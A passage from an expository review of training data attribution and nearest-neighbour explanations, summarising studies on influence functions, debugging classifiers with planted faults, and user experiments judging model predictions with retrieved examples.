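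Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, the only measure that did well in all their tests. Its near-perfect score in the class test is somewhat inflated, because a training example's gradient depends on its label. For a simple linear classifier, they show that the measure equals the cosine of the model's errors on the two cases multiplied by the cosine of the inputs. The error part is never negative when the labels match and can be negative when they differ, which favors examples with the right label. In the subclass test, the error part alone did no better than chance, so the full measure's 75% there is more impressive.

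Influence functions did badly because their scores depend on the length of a training example's gradient as well as its direction. An example that the model still fits poorly, such as an outlier, has a long gradient. Suppose one example has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the new case, and another has length 100 and a cosine of 0.02. The second scores higher, at 2 against 0.9, although its gradient points in an almost unrelated direction. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few images with extreme gradients were retrieved repeatedly, whichever image was being explained.

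The influence functions may still have been right about influence. If deleting an odd picture of a dog would change the model's answer about a cat, a faithful influence display should include the dog. The class tests measure plausibility. Hanawa and colleagues justify them by arguing that a mismatched example looks like an error, and they cite evidence that people stop using algorithms they see making errors. No users took part in the tests. A neighbour with a different label may also be the one a doctor most needs to see.

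A method can also pass the class test without explaining anything about the individual case. *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) examined a popular method that divides a network's output into contributions from the training examples. The method returned the same three training images, in the same order, for four different test images that the network put in the same class. If all three have the right label, the method scores 100% on the class test. The cause was again a term that depended only on the training example and outweighed the differences between test images. The method also had to retrain the network's last layer with an added penalty, and the examples changed with the strength of that penalty, so it was unclear which model they explained. Sui and colleagues derived a version that did not need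 the added penalty and returned different examples for different images.

### Choosing ten documents for a language model

Training data attribution is the search for the training documents behind a particular output of a language model. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish data that shaped a model's behaviour from sources that support what it wrote. An encyclopedia article may confirm an answer even if the model learned the fact elsewhere. They also cite research on tracing facts in which influential passages supported an answer through general patterns about names and relationships, without stating the fact. A reader who saw those passages might well conclude that the search had failed.

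People can read only a few documents, so an explanation has to leave out most of the ranked training examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested the effect of this limit in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on a collection of instructions and responses, then tried to explain 1,000 outputs with sets of 1, 5, 10 or 25 examples from a pool of 86,600.

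They score a set by what they call selection relevance. The software mixes the gradients of the chosen examples, with weights that are never negative and add up to one, to imitate the gradient of the output. The score is

selection relevance = (average squared length of the output's gradient) / (average squared error of the imitation).

They report it in decibels, where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. At 0 dB, the mixture is no better than a list of zeros. These are the results for sets of ten:

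| How the software chose the ten examples | Selection relevance |
|---|---|
| Most influential, by an approximate influence function | −22.9 dB |
| Most influential, by gradient similarity | −22.3 dB |
| At random | −2.6 dB |
| Least influential, by either method | −0.1 dB |
| Most words in common with the output | 22.2 dB |
| Words in common, balanced with variety | 30.0 dB |

The ten examples that an influence method ranked highest reproduced the target gradient far less accurately than ten random ones. They scored −22.9 dB, which means the squared error was almost 200 times the squared length of that gradient. A likely reason is that the method picked outliers with very long gradients. Because the weights must add up to one, a mixture of long gradients cannot be scaled down to match a short one.

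Schoenegger and Roth argue that the least influential examples suit an explanation that supports the prediction, since removing them would disturb it least. But a set with gradients close to zero would also score about 0 dB, because its mixture would be close to a list of zeros. The result is therefore a poor argument for showing people the least influential documents.

Variety helped because the top-ranked examples often contained nearly identical prompts. Tailor and colleagues explain that most methods score each example separately, so near-duplicates all get full credit. Scoring every possible set would avoid this, but there are more than 10⁴² ways to choose ten examples from 86,600. Tailor and colleagues instead pick one example at a time, looking for the one that most reduces the remaining uncertainty about the output. With further approximations, each pick becomes a nearest-neighbour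 search among compressed gradients.

Schoenegger and Roth tested selection relevance by training the model for one more step on the chosen set and checking whether this made its original output more likely than a step on random examples did. The correlation with selection relevance was only 0.09 across all sets, but 0.58 among sets above 0 dB. High scores are therefore informative, but differences between low scores mean very little.

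Even the 30 dB sets are not known to have caused the outputs. Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge that the examples with shared words may have had little or no effect during training. Their score, like the tests from 2020, compares examples with a model. It does not measure whether ten documents help anyone understand an output, which they leave to future user studies.

### Different methods find different documents

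If all attribution methods estimated the same quantity, their rankings should be similar. Schoenegger and Roth (November 2026) tested this in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, using 12 methods from four families. One family compares gradients, another compares the model's internal states, a third uses separate embedding models, and the fourth counts shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters on five tasks and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 model-task combinations.

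They looked at agreement in three ways:

- Do the numbers that two methods assign to documents have a similar structure?
- Do the methods rank all the documents in a similar order?
- Given two documents, do one method's scores predict which of them the other method ranks higher?

Methods from the same family had broadly similar structure, but their full rankings agreed only moderately. Methods from different families agreed little, and the rankings of gradient methods and embedding models were barely correlated. On pairs of documents, where guessing is right half the time, accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. The only combinations from different families to exceed 65% were those that combined embedding models with shared words.

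Including the Hessian also made a large difference. Influence functions and plain gradient comparisons predicted each other's choices between two documents well, but their rankings had negligible correlation. These results may be compatible, because the pairwise test fits a separate rule for each output and so can also count a consistently reversed ranking as a success, even though such a ranking is useless for choosing ten documents to display.

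Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 pairs of result lists. Counting shared words often matched documents that used the same prompt template, whatever their subject. Other methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with questions about the model's knowledge cutoff, presumably because the model answers both with stock phrases.

The comparison cannot show which method is right, because it includes no independent measure of influence. But it does raise a problem for accountability, as Schoenegger and Roth point out, because someone in a dispute over training data could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company that says certain documents influenced an answer should therefore also have to say how it found them.

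### Searching 11 billion passages

Some developers have stopped trying to estimate influence at the scale of a full training corpus. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. The model routes predictions through named concepts, and the score for each word is an exact sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder. The model can also display training passages related to its output, but the exact sum does not cover these. Madsen and colleagues write that the Hessian inverse is "intractable" at their scale, so they retrieve similar passages instead. They call this a "scalable proxy" for influence and state that it is not a faithful or causal account.

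The search works as follows:

1. Before the model goes into use, a separate embedding model turns each of about 11 billion training passages into 1,024 numbers. Compression reduces these from 4,096 bytes per passage to 64, and the finished index takes up 808 gigabytes.
2. When Steerling produces a passage, the software averages its internal states into a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. A small network translates this list into the 1,024 numbers of the embedding model.
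4. An approximate nearest-neighbour search returns the training passages with the highest cosine.

The third step weakens the link to Steerling. Madsen and colleagues trained the translating network to reproduce the embedding model's output for the same text. If it did so perfectly, the search would return the same examples as the embedding model would, regardless of how Steerling represented the text. The randomisation test that Hanawa and colleagues used is meant to detect when the retrieved examples don't depend on the model being explained.

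Madsen and colleagues report one accuracy figure for the search. They used 1,000 passages from the index as queries, and the search returned the passage itself among the top ten results for 96.8% of them. This is a good result for such a heavily compressed index, but it only shows that the search can find passages already in the index. The figure would be just as high if none of the retrieved passages had affected the model's output.

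The display may still be useful, because the passages do come from the training data and a reader can find and check their sources.

### Removal effects are small and noisy

A person contesting a decision could correctly object that a training record may closely resemble theirs and still have contributed nothing to the output. Removing the record usually doesn't give a clear answer about whether it contributed either, when it is one example among many.

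Two models trained on the same data will differ a little, because their parameters start at random values and the data arrive in random order. *f-INE* (2025) warns that influence scores vary for the same reason, so an example that seems unimportant in one training run may matter in the next. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes retraining without one example as "not broken, just noisy". In a big dataset, removing a single example shifts the range of likely models so slightly that detecting the shift takes many training runs.

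*LoRIF* (2026) reports a check of this kind on a dataset of only 1,024 training passages. The researchers chose 50 passages for removal, then trained one model on the full dataset and 50 models with one of those passages missing from each. They kept the starting values and the order of the data the same across these models. They did this for 50 different random starts, so it took 2,550 training runs to test the removal of about a twentieth of the passages.

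Removing an example has an even smaller effect when the data contains similar ones. *Integrated Influence* (2025) observes that removal takes away only the information that no other example contains, which biases the measurement against typical cases. A model may have learned a pattern from a thousand similar patients, yet deleting any one of them would have no measurable effect. Showing similar patients would at least reveal that the pattern exists.

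Some removal effects are large enough to matter. On several datasets, *STRIDE* (2026) found that most of the influence came from a small fraction of the training examples. So some outputs have particular training examples worth finding, and a similarity search may miss them, as it would miss E among the five patients.

Removing whole groups of examples has larger effects, but even these can be disappointing. Matlin and colleagues report that Coalson's team traced toxic language from a model with 160 million parameters to its training documents. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest estimated influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

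The team then examined which words produced the documents' scores. Many high scores came from ordinary function words, or from odd words in harmless text. The team corrected for this and penalised only dense clusters of suspect words during training, which made up about 2% of the text. Toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. The training data strongly affected this behaviour, but the effect came from scattered fragments that a list of whole documents would not have identified.

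## Finding the causes of validation errors by looking at neighbours

A developer repairing a model can use any neighbour that helps find a real fault, even one that had no measurable effect on the prediction. Chen and Shah expect the neighbours of validation errors to suggest a better feature space or distance. Other researchers have used them to look for wrong labels, gaps in the training data and spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the task.

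Most published examples are successes that the researchers picked themselves. The results are much less encouraging in the few controlled tests, where someone plants a fault and other people try to find it.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the validation data and collect the cases it gets wrong. Set some of them aside unread.
2. For each of the other errors, retrieve the nearest training examples. For a neural network, measure the distances in its embedding.
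3. Read the case and its neighbours side by side, with their labels.
4. Write down a possible cause that is specific enough to be wrong.
5. Change one thing, such as a batch of labels, a feature or the distance.
6. Retrain the model if necessary, then count the errors again, both among the cases set aside and in the validation data as a whole.

A change designed around a few cases may fix only those cases, so the unread errors are used to check whether it also fixes others. The overall error count shows whether the change has caused new errors elsewhere.

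Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, recommend editing the validation cases to see whether the predictions change, a check that needs no retraining. They suspected that a hate-speech classifier relied on certain harmless words. When they masked the word "white" in tweets that contained it, 33.3% of the predictions changed, compared with an average of 1.8% for a random word.

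### What the neighbours suggest

| What the developer sees | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with little in common with the case | The features or the distance | Add, drop or rescale features |
| Apt neighbours with wrong labels | Labelling errors | Correct them and check others from the same source |
| Apt neighbours with correct but conflicting labels | A missing feature | Record what distinguishes them |
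| Neighbours that share an incidental trait with the case | A spurious correlation | Add examples that break the link |
| Neighbours that are all far away | Missing data | Collect more cases like this one |

These are only starting points, and one set of neighbours can fit several rows. If a patient's neighbours all come from the same hospital, the model may be relying on some mark of that hospital, or the hospital may have mislabelled its records. Neighbours that look irrelevant are especially hard to interpret, because the developer may not see the resemblance the model uses. "Far away" has no fixed meaning in an embedding, so the developer has to compare the distances with those of cases the model got right.

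### Wrong labels

Microsoft's search engine Bing has a component that rates proposed spelling corrections on a scale from "Perfect" to "Bad". Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu report in *Debugging Machine Learning* that when its developers retrained it with new data, it became more accurate overall but made some embarrassing mistakes. For example, it gave a high rating to shortening "Portland or" to "Portland", although "or" stands for Oregon and there are several Portlands.

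The training data contained millions of items, too many to read, so Cadamuro and colleagues searched for a small set of items whose labels, if changed, would remove the Portland mistake. Three of the top five items were shortenings, such as "Dayton-TN" to "Dayton", labelled "Perfect". The other two were similar, such as "waterloo wi" to "waterloo", but were labelled "Bad", so the inconsistency was easy to see. The developers traced it to an error in how one training file was labelled. When they fixed the file and retrained the model, the mistake disappeared and overall performance improved.

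This example shows the whole procedure working, although the search ranked items by influence rather than distance. It is also a single success, with no count of the cases where the top five items did not reveal the cause of an error.

Kabra, Robie and Branson, in *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors*, tested the idea more systematically, on software that biologists use to classify the behaviour of fruit flies. They designed a distance to approximate influence. It starts from a large set of classifiers that fit the training data about equally well:

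distance(x, x′) = share of these classifiers that give x and x′ different answers.

Features that are irrelevant to the task have little effect on this distance, whereas they can distort an ordinary distance between measurements.

For 12 behaviours, Kabra and colleagues took cases that the classifier got wrong and found the 25 nearest training examples with the opposite label. They reversed those labels and retrained the classifier. On a scale where 1 is a confident prediction, the typical score improved by between 0.23 and 0.77, depending on the behaviour. Reversing the labels of random examples improved it by only 0.06 to 0.23. An ordinary distance measure sometimes did nearly as well as theirs. For flies walking backwards, it improved the score by 0.51, compared with 0.58 for theirs. This is good evidence that the retrieved examples affected the errors, but reversing all their labels is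 not a way to repair the classifier, since many of the labels may have been correct.

They did repair the classifier for "body turns", where their idea of what counted had drifted as they labelled. After looking at the neighbours of wrong predictions, they removed 95 labelled examples and added 125, in a training set of 2,854. On new video frames where the old and new classifiers disagreed, the old one was wrong 80% of the time and the new one 20%. When two classifiers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so these figures show which is better but not how often either is wrong overall.

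### Missing features and missing data

The most complicated fly classifier, which detected flies turning themselves upright, had 21,000 features but still misclassified 171 of its own negative training examples as positive. Kabra and colleagues grouped these errors by similarity and compared the largest group, of 27, with the 10 nearest true positives. Any cut-off on a single feature made at least eight mistakes in separating the two sets, so they concluded that the features were inadequate for this kind of case. However, a combination of features might still have separated the sets. The decisive test would have been to add a new feature and measure again.

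Cadamuro and colleagues suggest that influential examples that nobody would expect to be similar may also be a sign of a missing feature. In the Bing case, a model with no information about place names would be unable to distinguish the abbreviation "or" from the word "or".

Distance from the training examples can reveal gaps in the training data. Kabra and colleagues examined genetic lines of flies for which a classifier reported an extremely high number of positives. In some lines, the flies did perform the behaviour often. In others, the classifier seemed to be producing false positives, and more of its positives were far from every positive training example. They suggest adding data from these lines to the training set.

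Singla, Chegini and colleagues, in *Data-Centric Debugging*, automated this kind of repair for photographs. They collected about 950,000 Flickr images of 160 types of object that image classifiers often get wrong, using the search terms as rough labels. They then split the classifier's errors into 1,031 "seed" images and 719 held-out images. For each seed image, they added to the training data up to 46 of the most similar Flickr images with the same label, after removing any too close to the test images. They retrained the classifier and tested it on the held-out errors.

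| Images added to the training data | Correct on held-out errors | Correct on ordinary test images of the 160 types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.9% |
| Random Flickr images | 20.2% | 63.9% |
| All the Flickr images | 23.1% | 49.2% |
| Images similar to the seed errors | 29.6% | 64.6% |

The original classifier scores 0% because the held-out set contains only images that it got wrong. Random additions corrected 20.2% of them, so a developer who counted only corrected errors would conclude that almost any change had worked. Additions chosen by similarity corrected 29.6%, and the fair estimate of what similarity contributed is the difference, 9.4 percentage points. The improvement looked larger on the seed images, at 36.3%, which is why the developer needs to measure it on errors that played no part in the repair.

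This experiment shows that similarity search is useful for choosing new data, but not that neighbours explain errors, because nobody had to read the neighbours or name a cause. Singla and colleagues also retrieved neighbours for photographs of common objects in various settings, such as snow or night, using four embeddings. All four preserved the type of object much better than the setting. If a model fails on birds in snow, a developer who looks at the neighbours may therefore see birds with no snow and miss the cause.

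### Colour words and contradiction

In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed case of neighbours revealing spurious correlations. They studied language models that read two sentences and decide how the second relates to the first. The answer is "entailment" if the second must be true given the first, "contradiction" if it cannot be, and "neutral" otherwise. For each training pair, they stored the output of the model's last layer and put the coordinates on a common scale so that none would dominate. They then retrieved the closest training pairs for each validation error.

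In one validation pair, the first sentence describes a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the second describes his feet as not touching the ground. The correct label is entailment, but the language model BERT predicted contradiction. Its four nearest training pairs were about two boxers, a woman drinking from a bottle, a woman with dogs and a woman running. None involved jumping, but all four mentioned colours and were labelled contradiction. Rajani and colleagues guessed that BERT had learned to associate colour words with contradiction.

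They checked this with LIME, a method that removes words from the input, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. The colour words had some of the highest weights. LIME does not use the training examples, so this is useful confirmation, but only for the one prediction they tested.

They then trained BERT on a corrective dataset. Its creators had asked people to edit each example just enough to change its label, which should stop a model from relying on incidental words. This increased the number of training pairs from 1,666 to 8,330. BERT now answered correctly about the jumping man, and LIME showed that it no longer relied on the colours.

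The corrective data also introduced a new problem. In another pair, the second sentence states that one man is dressed up for a night out and the other is not. BERT had correctly labelled this pair neutral before the correction, but now labelled it contradiction. The pair's four nearest neighbours previously had no obvious trait in common, but after the correction all four contained the word "not" and three were labelled contradiction. LIME gave "not" the highest weight.

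This time Rajani and colleagues also measured the effect over many examples. The word "not" occurred about 37% of the time in the original training data and 60% in the corrective data. On entailment examples that contained a negation, BERT's accuracy was 10% lower after training with the corrective data than without it. These measurements are much stronger evidence than the neighbours alone, and the colour finding has no comparable count to support it.

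The jumping man example shows why a count is necessary. After the correction, its four nearest pairs also contained negations, but all four were labelled entailment. Someone who read only those pairs might have concluded that BERT associated "not" with entailment, the opposite of what the accuracy figures suggest.

Rajani and colleagues also tested whether the retrieved examples affected the model's accuracy. They removed the 10% of the 1,666 training pairs that their search returned most often, retrained BERT from scratch, and averaged the results over three random starts. Accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. Increasing the share removed from 10% to 30% lowered accuracy by a further 6%, compared with 4% for random removal. They take this as verification that predictions are closely related to their neighbours.

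The experiment shows only that frequently retrieved examples are valuable to the model as a whole, perhaps because they are typical of many others. It does not show that the four pairs about colours caused the mistake about the jumping man. To show that, Rajani and colleagues would have had to remove those four pairs and see whether the prediction changed, and removing so few might well have had no effect.

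Their results on wrong labels are more directly useful. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training pairs, about 167, and tried to find them with a simple rule, which flagged the training pair nearest to a validation case if its label differed from BERT's prediction for that case. The rule found 73% of the planted errors, and 84% of the pairs it flagged were genuine errors, so a developer would have had to read roughly 145 pairs to find 122 mistakes. If the training pairs were instead ranked by how badly BERT fitted them, a developer would have had to read about 65% of the data to find as many.

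Random mislabelling may be easier to detect than real mistakes, which often affect a whole group of similar examples, as in the Bing file. If all the neighbours have the same wrong label, the model will probably learn it, so the prediction and the label will agree. Neighbours also don't always have such a large advantage over other methods. Kabra and colleagues searched a set of insect photographs for ladybirds mislabelled as leaf beetles and damselflies mislabelled as dragonflies. Sorting the images by distance worked well, but sorting them by the scores of classifiers that had not trained on them was only slightly worse. The researchers argue that neighbours are mainly useful because they give the person checking a label some context.

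### Insects and their backgrounds

Kabra and colleagues used the same insect photographs, from the large image collection ImageNet, to train classifiers for 28 kinds of insect, and displayed some of the errors with their four nearest training images. In the selected examples, the images had the background in common, not the insect. The researchers describe this as anecdotal evidence that the classifier makes strong use of backgrounds, which would be a spurious correlation.

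Even if the classifier does rely on the background, this may not be a fault. Kabra and colleagues point out that many insects live only in particular habitats, so the background can be a sensible clue. It would be a problem if the classifier were used on insects in a laboratory dish. Looking at the neighbours can't show whether the reliance is a fault, because that depends on where the classifier will be used. Kabra and colleagues also didn't test their guess, for instance by putting the insects on different backgrounds.

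Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed a pattern in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. When the model got a question like "Is X the same as Y?" wrong, the most influential training examples often had the same form, whatever their subject. To test whether the model relied too much on the form, they changed the questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the answers changed.

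### How four neighbours can mislead

The neighbours of an error always have something in common, and a reader who looks for a pattern will usually find one. Suppose that 40% of the training pairs labelled contradiction mention a colour. Four of these pairs drawn at random would all mention a colour about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴), so finding this in four neighbours would be strong evidence against chance if the reader had decided in advance to look for colours. But if the reader could have noticed any of 50 such traits, each equally common and independent of the others, the chance that at least one appears in all four pairs is 73%.

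Real neighbours are even more likely to share traits, because the search picks them for their similarity. A better test is to choose the trait first, then compare how often it occurs among the neighbours of other errors and those of correct predictions with the same label. If the trait is equally common in both groups, it doesn't explain the errors.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether a convincing pattern is a correct one. They showed 15 participants groups of photographs in which an object detector had often failed. For each group, the participants described the kind of image they thought was causing trouble, such as photographs in snow. The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that fitted each of the 180 descriptions and estimated

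gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on those that fit the description.

A description counted as correct if the gap was above a chosen threshold, for example 20 percentage points.

People gave correct descriptions more often when an algorithm had grouped similar errors than when the errors were random. But a description that fitted more of the 20 images on the screen was not significantly more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same group differently. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a weak relationship between fit and correctness. The groups consisted of errors, not training examples, but looking at neighbours also involves drawing a general claim about the model from a few similar images.

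*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) describes how software can group test errors by the training examples that most influenced them. The developer then looks for a cause that would explain the whole group, so a coincidence in one set of neighbours carries less weight.

### Practitioners at work

Developers may not follow the procedure carefully. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, observed 18 machine learning practitioners for an hour each as they looked for faults in a classifier of ten bird species. The researchers had built the faults into the data, for example by making sure that a cactus appeared in every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker and in no other training photograph. The practitioners could browse images, see which pixels mattered to a prediction, and search lists of the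 concepts that the model seemed to use. The tool did not retrieve nearest training examples, so the study shows how people reason from explanations but does not test how well neighbours work.

Two-thirds of the practitioners identified faults, and the average was 3.5 faults with a suitable correction for each. Experience with image models generally helped, but three experienced people found fewer than two faults because they did not think of debugging as inspecting features. Comparing images was important. Only two people could suggest a plausible cause for one rare mistake that had no similar errors to compare it with.

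Some of them made a wrong guess from very few images, did not check it further, and proposed a correction for a fault that did not exist. One decided early that the model was biased towards colour, found images of several species that seemed to agree, and stopped looking for anything else. In earlier interviews about their usual methods, most practitioners had skipped testing their guesses altogether. A neighbour display would give them more images to generate guesses from, but they already did this easily.

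They also tended to overlook correct predictions. Unless the researchers prompted them, they did not consider that the model might recognise a woodpecker correctly because of the cactus. Some found such faults by accident while investigating an error.

### Tests with planted faults

A controlled test needs a model with a fault that the researchers know about but the participants don't. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) reviews ways to set up such a test. In one design, some participants see predictions with explanations and others see only the predictions, and the researchers compare how many in each group identify the fault or distrust the model. In another, participants choose between a faulty model and a sound one that score about the same on validation data.

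Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked nine graduate students, all familiar with similar models, to find planted faults in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one version, the researchers had inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive training reviews. Each student tried three kinds of explanation on different faults, with ten misclassified reviews for each. Students could also type new text into the model to test a guess.

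| Explanation | Planted words identified | Average number of tries with the model | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| Important words highlighted in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
| Influential training reviews with important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

Most of the students who saw only the training reviews gave up early, even though conditions were favourable. They knew that the fault involved particular words, and the researchers had added those words to the test reviews as well. The study is small, but the difference is large, and the obvious explanation is that a film review contains hundreds of words and nothing on the screen showed which of them made it influential. The researchers had a similar difficulty with the hate-speech classifier. They found no obvious problem by reading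 influential tweets, but they did find one by looking at lists of important words.

These reviews were influential ones, not nearest neighbours. In a separate test without users, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that distance sometimes works better. They looked for a common fault in sentence-pair models, the tendency to label a statement true if it repeats words from the first sentence. The top highlighted word appeared in both sentences 71.6% of the time with training pairs chosen by distance in the embedding, and 37.9% of the time with influential pairs.

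In the largest test, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged dog-breed classifiers. The faulty classifiers had learned to associate one breed with a planted signal, such as a small text tag in the image. To confirm this, the researchers added the signal to images of other breeds and checked that the prediction switched to the linked breed more than 85% of the time.

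Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals and others did not. All of them rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
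| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Training images made people more cautious than no explanation did, but equally so about the faulty model and the sound one, and a warning did not help them tell the two apart. Only participants given both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model, and those scores require someone to choose which concepts to test.

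The result is limited evidence against nearest neighbours, because Adebayo and colleagues ranked the training images by estimated influence, using a simplified copy of the network. People might do better with images that are close in the network's own embedding. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of post hoc explanation can expose an unknown spurious correlation, and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective.

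*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) found that the choice of neighbours can improve people's judgements of whether individual predictions are right. In the procedure above, however, the developer already knows which predictions are wrong and needs to find out why.

Adebayo and colleagues found another problem, which better neighbours would not solve. When a model relied on a planted signal, a larger share of its top-ranked training images came from the correct class. Hanawa and colleagues used class agreement to compare similarity measures, so on their test the faulty model's explanations would have looked better than the sound model's.

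This procedure starts from validation errors, so it can miss faults that don't cause any. If a hospital puts a tag on every X-ray of a certain condition, in both the training and validation data, the model will get the tagged X-rays right and the developer won't look at their neighbours. The pneumonia patients with asthma would have escaped notice in the same way. Training examples could still expose the model's reliance on the tag if the developer started from a tagged image and noticed that the top-ranked training images had the tag too.

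To find such a fault, the developer has to retrieve neighbours for correct predictions as well, or obtain validation cases where the pattern does not hold, perhaps from a hospital that does not use the tag. Pezeshkpour and colleagues believe that building a suitable validation set is the biggest challenge in this kind of debugging.

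## Experiments with non-specialists who are shown neighbours

Someone deciding whether to act on a prediction doesn't know if it is right, unlike a developer studying known errors. Neighbours help that person only if they make it easier to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Researchers have mostly tested this on tasks anyone can attempt, such as recognising animals or estimating house prices.

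### How the experiments keep score

In the usual design, a participant sees an input such as a photograph, the model's label for it and one type of explanation, then accepts or rejects the label. The score is the accuracy of person and model together:

accuracy = (share of labels that are right × share of right labels accepted) + (share that are wrong × share of wrong labels rejected).

Participants' accuracy can rise even if they get no better at spotting errors. Suppose that participants without neighbours accept 80% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones, and that neighbours raise both figures by ten percentage points. If the model is right 90% of the time, participants' accuracy rises from 78% to 86%. If it is right half the time, their accuracy stays at 70%. In this example, neighbours make people more willing to accept the model's labels, which improves accuracy only if the model is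 right more than half the time.

The results therefore need splitting by whether the model was right. A simple summary is

gap = share of right labels accepted − share of wrong labels accepted.

In the example, the gap is 40 points with or without neighbours. An explanation that informs people should widen this gap, whereas one that only persuades them raises both shares and leads to over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong.

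### Lorikeets and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used this design with a standard neural network that labels 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They had 161 lay people judge its labels for ImageNet's 1,000 types of animal and object, and another 159 judge its labels for 120 breeds of dog. Some people saw only the network's confidence score. Others also saw either one of three kinds of heatmap, which highlight parts of the photograph, or three nearest neighbours.

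The search for neighbours was post hoc and covered only training images with the predicted label, so the neighbours' labels always matched the prediction. If the network called a bird a lorikeet, the screen showed the three lorikeets most like it, even if the bird was another species. Before each question, all participants, including the control group, also saw three random training photographs that the network had confidently and correctly given the predicted label. The experiment therefore measures what the nearest examples add to these random ones.

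The network was right on a third of the images and wrong on a third. The researchers had altered the pixels of the remaining third, too slightly for people to notice easily but enough to make the network give a wrong label. Across all the ImageNet images, people shown neighbours were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those shown only a confidence score and 72.1% to 73.9% for those shown heatmaps. The advantage over two of the heatmaps was statistically significant, but the researchers do not report a significant advantage over the confidence score.

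Seeing neighbours significantly reduced participants' accuracy on dogs, from 61.7% to 57.2%. Rejecting every label without looking would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs.

On the unaltered photographs, the split looks like this:

| Images | Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Confidence score only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 46.4 |
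| ImageNet | With three neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 52.6 |
| Dog breeds | Confidence score only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 16.8 |
| Dog breeds | With three neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% | 12.6 |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement on ImageNet to the contrast that neighbours can provide. When the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the three neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Neighbours also helped people accept correct labels for difficult pictures. In one photograph, an African hunting dog was partly hidden, but the neighbours showed the animal close up.

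This explanation fits some errors better than others. Neighbours helped people catch errors most when the network's confidence score was low, which already gave people a reason for doubt. When the network was wrong with a confidence below 30%, people who saw neighbours rejected 88.6% of its labels, compared with 78.6% for people who didn't. When it was wrong with a confidence of 80% or more, the figures were 44.8% and 43.2%. At confidence levels between these, people who saw neighbours caught a slightly smaller share of the errors, although many of the pictures they misjudged had debatable labels.

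With dogs, people shown neighbours rejected fewer of the low-confidence errors (56.0%) than people shown only the confidence score (67.0%). The neighbours often came from a breed almost identical to the true one, such as a mountain dog next to a Gordon setter, and most participants could not see the difference. Results for altered photographs followed the same pattern. Neighbours improved accuracy on ImageNet by about four points, to 75.1%, but the confidence score alone worked best for altered dog photographs.

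The same answers about dogs can also support the opposite conclusion, that neighbours make people more accurate. The network correctly labels about 71% of the dog photographs in the original collection with high confidence. People shown neighbours accepted 97.5% of those labels, compared with 86.7% for the control group. When the researchers weighted each kind of unaltered image by how common it is, the neighbour group was the most accurate, at 82.9%. Software that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% scored 81.1%. A company could truthfully report that neighbours made its customers more accurate, even though those customers missed more of the model's mistakes.

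Knowing how the explanations work made little difference. In a small follow-up with machine learning researchers, six who saw neighbours scored 76.7% on ImageNet, almost the same as the lay group, and five who saw heatmaps scored 68.0%. The dog group lacked knowledge of dogs. Doctors know their subject, but experiments with doctors are needed to find out whether that knowledge protects them.

### Marking what matches

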